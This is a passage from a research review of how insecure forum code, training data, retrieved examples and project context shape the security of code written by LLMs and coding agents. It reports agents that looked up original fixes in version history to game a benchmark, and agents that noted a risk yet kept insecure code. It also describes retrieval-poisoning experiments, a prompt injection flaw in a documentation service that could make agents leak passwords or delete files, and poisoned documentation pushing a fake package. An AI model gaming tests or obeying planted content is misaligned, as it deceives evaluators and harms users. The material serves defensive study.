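Developers have since gone from asking assistants for code to letting agents edit their projects. Klemmer and colleagues cite a 2023 Stack Overflow survey in which about 70% of professional developers used AI tools or planned to. According to the JetBrains survey, most now use coding agents every week. The interviewees used AI widely while mistrusting it, so wide use isn't evidence of trust. People may also use agents every day without reading the changes closely.

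Coding agents have changed the work left for the developer. In the trials from 2022 and 2023, people had to decide whether to accept each suggestion, then fit it into the program and run it. An agent can do all of this before the developer looks at the result. This removes the main barrier in Wu and colleagues' survey, which was making code fit its context, but it also removes an occasion when the developer would have had to read the code. If the agent has run the tests too, it has already done the check that many developers relied on. The developer still has to look for problems that the tests miss, such as a fixed key, and most of Oh and colleagues' participants did not find those even in short pieces of code.

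A developer using an agent also sees less of where the code came from. Someone who copies a snippet from Stack Overflow can see the answer's date, the comments and usually some competing answers. According to Lopez and colleagues, threads about security often stay active for months or years after the asker has accepted an answer, as users add news about libraries and explain how attacks work. Someone who approves an agent's change usually sees the new lines beside the old ones and the agent's summary. The agent may have read a forum page, but the page's date and comments don't appear in the change. If the code came from the model's training, there is no page to show. Agents also rarely warn users about insecure code on their own.

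How much the loss of this information matters depends on whether developers used it. Losing scores and accepted-answer ticks matters little, since they were poor guides to security. Comments are more useful, but many insecure answers had no warning, and few of Bai and colleagues' respondents mentioned reading comments. Careful developers probably lose the most, since they would have noticed that an answer was ten years old or followed a commenter's link to a safer version.

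In the failed login example, a developer on the forum might have read in a comment that the empty TrustManager accepts any certificate. With an agent, the same developer sees a few empty methods, perhaps among dozens of other changed lines, and an app that now logs in. The change doesn't show that anyone ever objected to this code, so the developer has to recognise the problem without help.

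## Comparisons of model-written code with forum answers

How often a developer has to catch such a flaw depends partly on what models write when they have no example to copy. If models mostly reproduce their training data, their code should have much the same flaws as the forum's. Between 2022 and 2025, several teams tested this by giving models the questions or unfinished files that people had once worked from. Those models and their error rates are long out of date, but it is still useful to know how their flaws compared with the human ones.

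### ChatGPT and Stack Overflow on the same questions

Hamer, d'Amorim and Williams (2024), in *Just another copy and paste?*, started from the 1,429 Java answers that Chen and colleagues had labelled. They gave ChatGPT (a GPT-3.5 model from June 2023) the full text of the questions and asked for code that compiles. They looked for flaws with CodeQL, GitHub's program for detecting known patterns of faulty code. CodeQL needs Java code that compiles, and few forum snippets do. The comparison included only 108 of 3,739 snippets, each paired with one from ChatGPT, so the forum code in this study is unusually complete.

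CodeQL reported 248 flaws in ChatGPT's code and 302 in the forum's. This difference is statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the test treats every flaw as separate evidence, and one forum snippet had 24 of them. When the researchers compared the two snippets in each pair, which is fairer, they found no significant difference (p = 0.25). ChatGPT also had slightly more snippets with at least one flaw, 87 against 83. A developer choosing between the two sources would have had little reason to prefer either. (The paper's conclusion states that ChatGPT produced more vulnerabilities, which contradicts its results.)

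| Type of flaw | ChatGPT | Stack Overflow |
|---|---|---|
| Weak encryption or hash algorithm | 95 | 122 |
| Files or connections left open | 37 | 29 |
| Password or key written into the code | 36 | 20 |
| Improper certificate validation | 13 | 12 |
| Infinite loop | 8 | 0 |
| Misused random-number generator | 0 | 16 |

Some of these are ordinary bugs, because the team used CodeQL's rules for quality as well as security.

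If each type of flaw counts only once per snippet, ChatGPT's code had 158 flaws and the forum's had 183. Together they had 274 different flaws, so 67 of ChatGPT's, or 42%, must also have been in the forum's answer to the same question. Some of these would match by chance, since weak algorithms are so common in both sources, and others may have come from the question itself. Hamer and colleagues did not compare ChatGPT's answers with forum answers to unrelated questions, which would have shown how much overlap to expect by chance.

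### Encryption questions that already contained the flaw

The question's own influence is easier to see in a study of Java encryption. For *Time to Separate from StackOverflow and Match with ChatGPT for Encryption*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2024) chose 100 Stack Overflow posts with an accepted answer and at least one security violation. They gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 again) each question word for word and asked for a code example. Two reviewers checked the answers by hand against 13 rules, such as not using a fixed key.

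Only three answers were free of violations. ChatGPT carried over almost every violation in the questions, so it was mostly copying from its context, and the result is weak evidence of what it would have written from training alone.

When the researchers asked for a "secure" example, the number of answers without violations rose from 3 to 42. They then pointed to the faulty line in each remaining answer and asked whether it was secure, which removed the violations from another 26. Nearly all of the last 32 used CBC, an encryption mode that hides a message but doesn't reveal tampering. The reviewers counted every use of CBC as a violation because they couldn't see how the code would be used, so some of these answers may have been acceptable.

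GPT-3.5 could therefore give safe answers to many of these questions, but it rarely did unless someone asked for a safe answer. Pointing to the faulty line worked better than asking it to check every line, but developers can't do that if they don't know where the fault is.

### Finishing code that had once gone wrong

Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022), in *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, used real projects instead of forum posts. They took 153 C and C++ vulnerabilities published between 2017 and 2019. For each one, they deleted the vulnerable lines and everything below them, then asked GitHub Copilot, an early code-completion tool, to continue. They compared its first suggestion with the original code and with the developers' later fix. Three graduate students judged the suggestions that did not exactly match either.

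Copilot repeated the human developer's vulnerability in 51 cases (33%) and wrote the developer's fix in 39 (25%). The other 63 suggestions resembled neither, and nobody checked them for other flaws.

Asare and colleagues conclude that Copilot is not as bad as human developers. Their sample can't support that, because the developers had made a mistake in all 153 cases. Almost anyone who rewrote the code would have done better, including the same developers on a second attempt. The study does show that Copilot did not simply repeat what people had done.

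It also shows that memorised code is hard to recognise. Before the students' review, 66 of the 153 suggestions matched the project's code exactly, 35 the flawed version and 31 the fixed one. Both versions were public, so Copilot may have seen them in training. However, GitHub had reported that Copilot reproduced longer passages of its training code only about 1% of the time, and the code above the gap often makes the next line easy to guess. Asare and colleagues had no access to the training data and found no definitive evidence of memorisation.

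When the flaw was a missing input check, Copilot sometimes repeated the omission but never wrote the fix. A model can make this mistake without having seen a particular bad example, just by continuing with the next visible step.

### When a question contains insecure code

Developers also paste insecure code into a chat while asking about something else. For *Do LLMs Consider Security?*, Sajadi, Le and colleagues (2025) collected 300 Stack Overflow questions about Python or JavaScript in which CodeQL had found a vulnerability and the asker had not mentioned security. They put the questions to GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, and read all 900 responses to see whether the model warned the user.

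One user asked why some web addresses had extra characters at the end. The user's code contained `verify=False`, Python's equivalent of the empty TrustManager. All three models explained how to remove the characters, but none mentioned the disabled certificate check.

| Questions | GPT-4 | Llama 3 | Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum users had pointed out the flaw | 40% | 28% | 22% |
| Nobody had pointed it out, and the researchers had altered the code | 17% | 13% | 12% |

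The researchers altered the second set, for example by renaming variables, so that the models would be less likely to recognise it from training. They think the models warned more often about the first set because the models had learned from the forum's own warnings. This is plausible, but the two sets contain different questions, and a flaw that forum users notice may be easier to spot. Altering the first set as well would have distinguished between the two explanations.

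Sajadi and colleagues then took 50 questions that had drawn no warning from any model and added the phrase "Address security vulnerabilities". GPT-4 warned about 19 of the 25 flaws that forum users had pointed out, but only 6 of the 25 that they had not. When the team also included CodeQL's description of the flaw, GPT-4 addressed 24 of the first group and 20 of the second. But in four of the 50 cases, it discussed only the security problem and didn't answer the user's question.

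The models rarely gave warnings unprompted, but when they did give one, they explained the cause more often than forum users did (91 to 95% of the time, against 82%).

### Results from 2026

Models now write working code far more reliably. In July 2026, Ilya Kabanov gave 200 tasks to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and two Gemini models (3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash). Checkmarx, a company that sells software security products, paid for the study and says it did not influence the design or conclusions. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, these models wrote working code for 83 to 95% of the tasks, whereas older ones had managed 44 to 61%. Only 24 to 36% of the answers both worked and avoided the flaw that the task was meant to expose. (Checkmarx's *The Weather Report*, the funder's page about the study, gives this as a share of the working code, which would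 make the secure-pass rate slightly lower.)

These rates are low partly because of how the tasks were chosen. Some came from CyberSecEval, a set of short coding problems, and the rest from SusVibes (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, 2026). Like Asare's sample, SusVibes consists of cases where developers introduced a vulnerability. Each task places the model in the real project and asks for a feature in which security matters, without any guidance on how to make it secure. The scores show how often a model avoids a known mistake, and the rate of flaws in everyday code is probably much lower.

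Endor Labs, another security company, ran commercial agents on SusVibes in February and March. Its *Is AI Coding Safe?* (2026) reports that an agent using GPT-5.4 scored 62.6% for working code and 17.3% for security, while one using Claude Opus 4.6 scored 84.4% and 7.8%. Some agents had looked up the original fix in the project's version history, so the company added a check to detect this and correct the scores.

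The same models do better on easier tasks. Veracode, which also sells security testing, gave 11 new models 80 tasks. Its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) ranks GPT-5.5 first, with secure code in 68% of the tasks. GPT-5.5 can't have scored above 36% in Kabanov's test. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, since Kabanov also required the code to work, while Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter But Not Safer* (2026) reports only that nearly all the code compiled.

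Veracode's average score has stayed at about 56% over four years and more than 100 models. Scores depend much more on the type of flaw than on the size of the model. In Veracode's *2026 GenAI Report Infographic* (2026), large, medium and small models scored 53%, 51% and 51%, but only 15% of the code was safe from cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a web page to run their code in another visitor's browser. Newer models had taken the top places by the end of October. *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) names Claude and GPT-6 as the leaders in its headline and describes progress as slow.

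All three companies sell products that find such flaws, so they benefit when models score badly. But SusVibes, an academic study, found a similar gap, with 79.3% of working solutions insecure.

### Flaws in released applications

Benchmarks can't show what ends up in software that people use. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) studied programs that users built by prompting an agent, usually without reading much of the code. They searched GitHub for traces left by the tools Claude Code and Lovable. They kept projects in which an agent made the first commit (a saved set of changes) and wrote at least 90% of the commits and lines of code. This left 9,041 applications, nearly all for the web.

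The researchers randomly picked 200 of the 984 web applications that were online. Two AI agents audited each one twice, using different security instructions, and produced 11,150 reports, many of them duplicates. Another agent then tested whether an attacker could exploit each flaw. Two researchers reviewed the 1,287 flaws that remained and confirmed 1,186. Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one confirmed flaw, and the researchers rated about two-thirds of the flaws as high or critical severity.

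Without a similar audit of applications written by people, we can't say whether 91% is unusually high. The breakdown by cause is more useful here. Two of the researchers read the code, comments and commit history behind each flaw and sorted the flaws into eight groups:

- 658 in which the agent left out a protection that nobody had asked for, such as checking input
- 174 in which it chose something suitable only for a demonstration
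- 110 in which it added a protection in one place but not in others that needed it
- 100 in which it fixed an error by weakening security
- 72 that depended on the user to do something, such as keeping secret files off GitHub
- 50 in which it left a security task for later and never returned to it
- 13 that relied on an invented technical detail, such as a function that doesn't exist
- 9 in which it followed an insecure instruction

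None of the groups is for copied examples, but the study could not have detected most copying. The researchers did not compare the code with forum posts, and commits don't show what an agent had read. A fixed key that an agent took from a web page would probably be in the second group. The empty TrustManager would fit the fourth, whether the agent found it online, remembered it from training or worked it out from the error message. Deng and colleagues therefore can't tell whether any of the 1,186 flaws came from a copied example.

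### Whether forum code is the cause

These studies do not establish whether models write insecure code because they learned from insecure forum code. The best test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the forum's insecure snippets, and compare the results. None of these teams did this, and researchers outside the AI companies rarely have access to the training data.

Smaller experiments show that flaws can pass from training data into a model's code. Oh and colleagues deliberately caused this by poisoning the model in their trial, and a review, *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025), describes a study in which vulnerabilities in the training data reappeared in the output. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce (2021) was certain that Copilot had learned from buggy code because it had processed so much unchecked code. But that code came from open-source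 projects on GitHub, so even if training data explains a flaw, the forum may have had little to do with it.

In the Java comparison, most of the flaws in the forum's code and ChatGPT's code did not match, though we would expect a close match if the forum were the main source. Hamer and colleagues asked why there were any differences if ChatGPT had learned from sites such as Stack Overflow. They suggest that a model combines many sources, which may remove some flaws. Combining sources could also hide the forum's influence, so the weak match doesn't rule out that influence.

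Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) attributes models' low scores in Java, the language in which they score worst, to insecure older code in the training data. Java does have a lot of old code, but Veracode doesn't appear to have tested this explanation against others, such as the Java tasks being harder.

The training-data explanation also does not easily explain why models avoid ordinary bugs more often than security flaws. Public code contains many of both, yet models now produce working code in most of Kabanov's tasks and secure code in about a third. This is probably because AI companies train models on problems that can be marked by automatic tests, most of which check whether code works, not whether it is secure. If so, models have learned to avoid the mistakes that the tests catch, much as developers on the forum corrected the errors they could see.

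The wording of the request also matters, even when the training data stays the same. Deng and colleagues chose 70 of the flaws they had found, restored each project to its state before the flaw, and asked an agent for the same feature again. They did this three times under each of eight conditions, changing one thing at a time. The baseline condition used GPT-5.6-Terra and a short request like one a non-expert would write.

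| Change to the basic version | Runs in which the flaw came back, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| None | 54 (26%) |
| Asked for code "ready for production" | 23 (11%) |
| Added a set of security instructions | 25 (12%) |
| Asked for well-structured code | 48 (23%) |
| Asked the agent to review its changes | 50 (24%) |
| Gave detailed technical instructions | 96 (46%) |
| Used a weaker model | 83 (40%) |
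| Used a stronger model | 55 (26%) |

The rate differed fourfold between the best and worst wording with the same model. Detailed instructions probably did harm because the agent followed them literally, as GPT-3.5 had followed the flawed code in the encryption questions. Training can't explain these differences between wordings, though it may still determine what a model writes by default. In 90 of the 434 runs where the flaw came back, the agent noted the risk but left the insecure code in place. Similarly, in some of Kabanov's tests, the models' plans included the right defence but their code left it out.

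In Kabanov's tests, a general reminder about security raised the secure-pass rate on the repository tasks by only 1 to 8 percentage points. Requiring the model to list possible attacks before writing code raised the overall rate to 43–49%. Adding a security review afterwards raised it to 47–56%, but took four to five times as much computation.

Forum answers also tend to leave out security measures that nobody asked for, so models may produce similar flaws for a similar reason, without having copied them. Deng and colleagues' experiment supports this for the largest group of flaws, which were missing protections that nobody had requested. These flaws recurred in 16 of 66 runs with the basic request, and in 4 of 66 when the request said the code had to be ready for production.

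## Experiments that gave models insecure examples to work from

Outside researchers can rarely change a model's training data, but they can control what is in its context. They can make the same request with a secure example and then with an insecure one, and compare the code the model writes. Most teams that have done this used retrieval-augmented code generation, in which a program searches a collection of existing code and adds the most relevant examples to the context before the model writes.

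### From request to example

Suppose a developer asks for a Java function that logs users in to a company server over TLS. The system works in four steps:

1. It takes the developer's request as a search query.
2. It scores every function in the collection by similarity to the query and keeps the best one, or the best few.
3. It places those functions in the model's context, next to the request.
4. The model writes the new function with the examples in front of it.

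The search in step 2 can compare words or meanings. BM25, a common word-based formula, gives a function a higher score the more words it shares with the request, and rare words count for more. The alternative is an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system then compares the list for the request, q, with the list for a piece of code, c:

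similarity(q, c) = (q · c) / (|q| |c|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom corrects for how large the numbers are, so two lists with the same proportions score 1.

Neither method considers security. A function with an empty TrustManager can come first simply because it logs users in over TLS.

Unlike the models in these experiments, a coding agent can decide whether to search for examples and can run its code afterwards. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how an insecure example affects the code once it is in the context than of how often an agent would fetch one.

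### The effect of one vulnerable example

*Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used 12,053 functions from real vulnerability fixes in C, C++, Java and Python, each in two versions, before and after the fix. The clean collection contained only the fixed versions. The requests described what each function does. Where the code had no suitable comment, a model wrote the description, and 86% of a manually checked sample of these descriptions were accurate.

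The team tested BM25 and an embedding model called JINA with four code-writing models. There was too much output to check by hand, so another model, DeepSeek-V2.5, judged whether each function was vulnerable, using notes on how past vulnerabilities had arisen and how developers had fixed them. In two checks, the judge was right 72 to 84% of the time, depending on the language. In the larger check, its precision and recall (the share of vulnerable functions it caught) imply that it wrongly flagged 12 to 19% of the fixed functions. False alarms may therefore account for much of the rates in the first column below, where every example was safe.

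| Code judged vulnerable, with JINA | Clean collection | One vulnerable example added for each request | Vulnerable code added, equal to 20% of the collection | The same, equal to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 42% | 32% | 41% |
| Llama-3 8B | 18% | 34% | 28% | 37% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 29% | 48% | 36% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 25% | 44% | 32% | 44% |

The 48% in the paper's abstract is CodeLlama's result, the highest of eight (four models with two search methods). CodeLlama's code was vulnerable 29% of the time with safe examples, so the insecure example accounts for 19 percentage points, compared with 16 to 19 for the other models.

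These averages understate the effect of a vulnerable example when the model receives it, because JINA selected it for only 38% of requests. If the other requests were unaffected, CodeLlama's rate must have risen by about 50 points (19 divided by 0.38) when the example was present, to nearly 80%. The same calculation gives a rate of about 60% for Llama-3.

The effect was probably this strong because the examples matched the requests so closely. The clean collection included the exact function each request described, and JINA ranked it first 79% of the time. The added example was probably often the same function before its fix, so the model was shown either the fixed or the unfixed version of the answer.

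With BM25, the added example raised the rates by only 3 to 6 points. When the team added nine vulnerable examples for each request, BM25 retrieved one of them only 7% of the time, yet the rates for Llama-3 and CodeLlama rose by 11 and 10 points. An example that never enters the context can't make code vulnerable, so part of that rise must have another cause, such as inconsistent judging.

For the last two columns of the table, the team added vulnerable code without using the requests to choose it. The effect was weaker relative to the amount added. About 2,400 vulnerable functions (20% of the collection) raised CodeLlama's rate by only 7 points.

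When there were five vulnerable examples for each request, giving the models three examples instead of one raised the average rate of vulnerable code slightly, from 46% to 49% with JINA and from 33% to 34% with BM25. The example's similarity to the request seemed to matter more. Code was vulnerable 28% of the time when similarity was below 0.2 and 53% of the time when it was 0.8 or above. Lin and colleagues suggest that models copy a close match more faithfully, which is plausible, but the closest examples were also more often vulnerable (42%, compared with 8% of the least similar), and that could explain much of the difference.

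Lin's team measured how closely the output resembled the original function but did not run the generated code, so there is no secure-pass rate. They also had no runs without an example, so their experiment, like those on developers, can't separate the harm that unsafe examples do from the help that safe ones give.

### Results from September 2026

All four of those models are now out of date. In *CodePoisonRAG*, Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026) ran a similar test on 85 Java and C tasks, with one vulnerable example written to fit each task. The intended flaw appeared in 80% of the answers from Qwen 3.5 9B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, and in 93% of those from Code Llama. When Code Llama received safe versions of the examples instead, the rate was 29%.

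Comments that falsely described the vulnerable code as safe made little difference. Without them, Code Llama's total fell only from 79 answers to 77, so its answers seem to have depended on the code rather than the comments.

The exact rates depend on which model judges the answers. The main judging model found the flaw in 68 of Qwen's 85 answers, while a second found it in all 85. Of the three models that wrote code, only Qwen is recent, and all three are small enough to run on a laptop. The researchers also switched off the models' built-in reasoning. The strongest current models might reject more of these examples, but the study did not test them.

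### Accidental flaws and planted ones

Both teams assume that somebody plants vulnerable code on purpose, whereas the studies of developers mostly measured honest mistakes. Once an example is in the context, the motive behind it makes no difference, because the model has only the text. But the motive does affect how likely the example is to get there, because an attacker can write code that closely matches an expected request, while code with an accidental flaw gets there only if it happens to be relevant.

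Accidental flaws can be much more common. *Give LLMs a Security Course* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined CodeSearchNet, a collection of open-source code that such systems often use. Of 841 pieces of Java code that called random-number functions, 684 (81%) used a weak generator. That figure doesn't separate harmless uses, such as shuffling a playlist, from dangerous ones, such as creating a password. The experiments used only functions whose flaws had been fixed. This made the comparison cleaner, but the study therefore didn't measure how an ordinary, uncleaned collection affects a model's code.

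The last column of the table above is perhaps the nearest substitute. Adding vulnerable code equal to 80% of the original collection makes the enlarged collection 44% vulnerable, close to the 45% of Java security answers on Stack Overflow that Chen and colleagues found insecure. With that mixture, 37 to 47% of the models' code was vulnerable, 15 to 19 percentage points more than with the clean collection. The comparison is rough because forum snippets differ from whole functions and the researchers chose vulnerable code that resembled typical entries in the collection.

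A small amount of bad code seems to matter much less. In the second paper, adding vulnerable code equal to 10% of the collection lowered the share of secure output only from 60.8% to 60.1%. If these results hold for real collections, occasional bad examples do little harm, but using a source as unreliable as the forum's security answers is a problem.

### Retrieving safe examples and security advice

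The second paper is mainly about CodeGuarder, a system that adds security advice to the context alongside the usual examples. Its library describes past vulnerabilities, with the cause and fix for each. A model splits each request into smaller steps, such as reserving memory and copying text. CodeGuarder looks up advice for each step and keeps the advice for the five riskiest steps, based on which flaws models produce most often.

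The team tested it on 1,916 tasks from CyberSecEval with four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. They used a rule-based detector to check whether the code was secure.

| Examples in the collection | Secure code without CodeGuarder | Secure code with CodeGuarder |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed functions only | 60.8% | 73.1% |
| Five vulnerable examples added for each request | 50.6% | 66.5% |
| Vulnerable code added, equal to 10% of the collection | 60.1% | 73.2% |

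The reported gains of 20%, 32% and 22% are relative increases, equal to 12, 16 and 13 percentage points. In the first row, advice helped even when all the examples were safe, probably because a safe example of one task doesn't cover every risk in another.

In the same tests, five vulnerable examples for each request lowered scores by about 10 points, and the advice raised them by about 12. This shows that retrieved material can improve a model's code about as much as it can damage it. It doesn't show whether safe examples help as much as unsafe ones harm, since explicit advice is more than an example.

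Advice helps less when the unsafe example fits the task closely. Gadey and colleagues repeated their test with CodeGuarder switched on, and the intended flaw still appeared in 40% of Qwen's answers, 60% of DeepSeek-Coder's and 71% of Code Llama's. CodeGuarder also increased the time to generate an answer from 5.2 to 9.2 seconds and the average number of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from 1,238 to 2,236.

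CodeGuarder didn't make models worse at ordinary programming. On two sets of short general problems, the share they solved at the first attempt rose by 0.4 to 2.4 percentage points. But the CyberSecEval tasks don't test whether the code works, so we don't know how many of the secure answers to those tasks were usable.

Shi and Zhang (2025), in *RESCUE*, measured both whether the code was secure and whether it worked. They point out that code that does nothing is always secure. One rival system they tested produced a higher share of secure code than theirs but the lowest share of working code. Their system, RESCUE, draws on 704 vulnerabilities and their fixes. A model summarises these into guidelines, such as replacing one risky function with its safe version. A program also trims each example to the lines that matter for the fix, because examples often contain a good deal of code that is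 irrelevant to the new task.

RESCUE also searches for advice differently. The model first writes a draft and lists what could go wrong with the task. The system then searches using the draft, its library calls and the list of risks. A request to read a settings file may not mention security, but the draft will show which function the model was about to use.

On 94 tasks with tests for both function and security, RESCUE's secure-pass rate averaged 4.8 points higher than the next-best method's across six models. The models kept 98.7% of their ability to write working code. The main drawback is that every request requires an extra draft and analysis. Newer systems such as *SEEK* (2026) and *CAT-RAG* (2026) let an agent direct the search.

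Gadey and colleagues mention SOSecure, which uses security discussions retrieved from Stack Overflow to find flaws in code that a model has already written and revise it. These discussions include warnings that developers often overlooked.

### What models take from a documentation page

In Acar and colleagues' experiment, developers who used official documentation wrote more secure code than those who used the forum, but they struggled to turn the documentation into working programs. Models seem to do this more easily, especially when the documentation includes an example.

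Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, gave four models tasks involving 1,017 functions from four less common Python libraries. They tested only whether the code worked. Without documentation, the average success rate was 18% to 41%, depending on the library. Retrieving five pages of official documentation increased it by a relative 83% to 220%.

The example code accounted for most of the improvement. When the researchers deleted it, the success rate of the strongest model, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, fell from 66–82% to 22–39%. Deleting the written description had little effect. These results overstate the value of examples, because the researchers built each task from the example on the page, so the page normally contained the solution. Deleting the example also made the right page harder to find.

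They therefore ran another test on 133 functions, using pages whose example differed from the task. All four models did better without the example. GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 79% to 83%, and the smallest model's rose from 66% to 78%. The models had often missed how the example differed from the task and copied usage that didn't apply. A fifth model, trained to reason before answering, did slightly better with the example. In Mindermann and Wagner's experiments with students, the effect of an example also depended on how well it fit the task.

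Models also tended to follow the example when it disagreed slightly with the text. Adding a wrong prefix to the function's name in the example cut GPT-4o-mini's success rate by 37%, compared with 3% when the wrong prefix was only in the text. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the same is true of security, but if it is, a sentence warning readers about an insecure example will do less good than correcting the example.

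Official pages can also give too little help with security even when none of their code is wrong. *Securely extending and running low-code applications with C#* (2023) describes another experiment by Gorski and colleagues, in which students with little programming experience had to implement a security feature. Nobody who used the standard official documentation did it correctly, but adding security information made a significant difference. A current model might be able to supply the missing information from its training. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test on agents, or measured how often they copy insecure or outdated examples from official pages.

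### Services that supply documentation to agents

Libraries change after a model's training ends, so several services now deliver current documentation directly to coding agents. One of them, Context7, had about 50,000 GitHub stars and more than 8 million downloads when researchers at Noma Labs found a serious flaw in it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks*. The service passed custom instructions on to agents without filtering them. An ordinary request for documentation could therefore lead an agent to send out stored passwords or delete files, according to *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database.

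Infosecurity Magazine calls the flaw critical, but VulnCheck's *Context7 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions* rates it medium, at 6.4 out of 10. BeyondMachines' *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* adds that the service's popularity rankings were easy to fake. Upstash, which owns the service, released a fix on 23 February 2026, five days after receiving the report.

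Another service, Context Hub, resembles the forum even more. In *Crowdsourced Context for Coding Agents*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng says he and a colleague built it to give agents context such as current documentation. Anyone can submit pages, and agents can leave notes for one another. Ng introduced it by asking whether there should be "a Stack Overflow for AI coding agents".

Mickey Shmueli, who develops a competing service called LAP, tested the risks in March 2026. LAP's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great* reports 240 runs in which a coding agent read altered documentation that recommended a software package that did not exist. Shmueli used private copies of the pages and submitted nothing to the public service. The results varied greatly between three of Anthropic's Claude models:

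- Haiku, the smallest, added the fake package to the project in all 80 runs and never warned the user.
- Sonnet added it in 35 of 80 runs. It gave a warning in 38, and in some runs it warned about the package and added it anyway.
- Opus, the most capable, never added it to the code. In 15 of 80 runs, however, it listed the package as a requirement in the project's instructions for future agents.

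The agents were told to follow the setup steps in the documentation, which made compliance more likely. An agent can check whether a package exists, but an insecure example such as a fixed encryption key looks like ordinary code and works when the agent runs it. Opus's caution about the nonexistent package is therefore weak evidence that it would reject an insecure example.

Context Hub's review process doesn't seem to have offered much protection. Its maintainers merged new documentation quickly but left proposed security fixes unreviewed. SC Media quotes Shmueli as finding no evidence of automatic scanning, though he couldn't rule out internal checks. Stack Overflow readers could at least comment on a bad answer, but when an agent fetches a page, there may be no person reading it.

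### How often agents open documentation

*From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026) analysed 557 real sessions in which developers used coding agents. The agents consulted documentation 1,615 times. They consulted reference pages for a library or service only 37 times (2.3%) and example files 17 times. More than half the time, they consulted files meant for agents, either instructions or the agents' own working notes. An unsafe recommendation in such a file, like the one Opus wrote, could therefore influence many later sessions.

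These figures cover only files in the project's repository. The method can't detect web pages an agent opened or documentation the model learned in training, so it doesn't show how often agents visit Stack Overflow or official sites.

Agents rarely ran tests right after reading documentation. They did so within their next three actions 0.5% of the time, compared with 2.2% at other points in the same sessions, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the stage of the work. Gao and Chen also found no case in which an agent visibly checked its code against the documentation, although a model could do this in its reasoning without it being visible.

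The developers in Acar's experiment searched the web for the error message when something failed. Gao and Chen counted 2,034 failed tests, failed builds and tool errors. The agent first read or searched the project's existing code in 43% of these cases, and first consulted documentation in the repository in only 5%.

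## Experiments with agents working among insecure code

Coding agents often read a project's existing code and may copy its flaws if it is insecure. Researchers have tested this by keeping the task the same and changing the code around it, first with tools that complete code as a developer types and more recently with agents.

### Completions beside safe and unsafe code

Pearce asked GitHub Copilot to fill in a Python function that removes an email address from every subscription in a database. Of 25 valid completions, 6 allowed SQL injection. Pearce then added another database function to the same file. None of 18 completions were vulnerable when the added function was safe, compared with 17 of 18 when it was unsafe. Fourteen other changes to the file, such as misspelled comments or a different database library, had much less effect, and each led to between 4 and 13 vulnerable completions.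 Asking for the code "in a secure manner" led to 10, more than the original 6, though a difference that small could be due to chance.

Code that has been commented out, or marked so that the computer skips it, can still affect what coding tools write. *Comment Traps* (2025) found that Copilot and the code editor Cursor produced more defective code when their context contained commented-out defective code. Telling the tools to ignore this code reduced the defects by at most 22%.

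Newer editors also suggest the developer's next edit, which the developer can accept by pressing Tab. The context for these suggestions includes recent edits and code from other files. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (Lyu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested them with safe code at the cursor and an insecure pattern elsewhere in the context. When the recent edits included an unsafe database query, an open model called Zeta repeated the flaw in 33% of tests. Four popular editors repeated it in 55% on average, ranging from 0% in Zed to 80% in Cursor. When a project's test files handled file paths unsafely, every suggestion for the code that users would run had the same flaw.

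These rates come from only ten cases for each part of the context, and the team didn't repeat the cases with safe code in place of the insecure code, so some of the flaws might have appeared without it. Their test with a deleted password avoids this problem, because the model could only have taken the password from the edit history. A simulated developer typed a password into the code and immediately undid the edit. In all 100 tests, Zeta suggested putting the password back.

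### Three versions of the same project

Agents might resist bad examples better than these tools, since they can explore a project, run their code and revise it. Sun and colleagues tested this in November 2026 by giving agents identical tasks in projects that differed only in the security of the related code:

- In the secure context, the related code is safe.
- In the insecure context, it has flaws that the new code could also have.
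- With no context, the project contains no related code.

They compared the secure-pass rates in these contexts, testing for vulnerabilities by running exploits against the code.

The rate with no context is the baseline for measuring how much harm the bad examples in the insecure context do and how much the good examples in the secure context help. The experiments on developers could not separate these effects.

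### Web applications with insecure neighbours

In the more tightly controlled of their two experiments, Sun and colleagues used 96 tasks, which covered 24 web applications in each of four programming languages. One task is to build TemplateForge, a service that lets users store text templates and import new ones from a file on the server. A careless version would let a user import any file on the server, including confidential ones. The request describes what the application should do but does not mention this risk.

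The project already contained up to five finished applications, written by two AI models, that could have some of the same kinds of flaw. The new application didn't depend on them, and the request didn't mention them. The researchers prepared a fix for each flaw, so they could make any of these applications secure or insecure without changing what it did. To score the agent's work, they tested its functions and attacked it through its web interface, for example by trying to read a file outside the permitted folder.

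They gave three agents three attempts at each task. The table shows the change in the secure-pass rate, in percentage points, compared with a project that had no neighbours. (The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol's loss and Claude Opus 5's gain follow from the averages and gaps that Sun and colleagues report.)

| Agent's model | Insecure neighbours | Secure neighbours | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
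| Claude Opus 5 | −2.1 | +2.8 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −3.5 | +9.0 | 12.5 |
| GLM 5.3 | −4.5 | +1.4 | 5.9 |
| Average | −3.4 | +4.4 | 7.8 |

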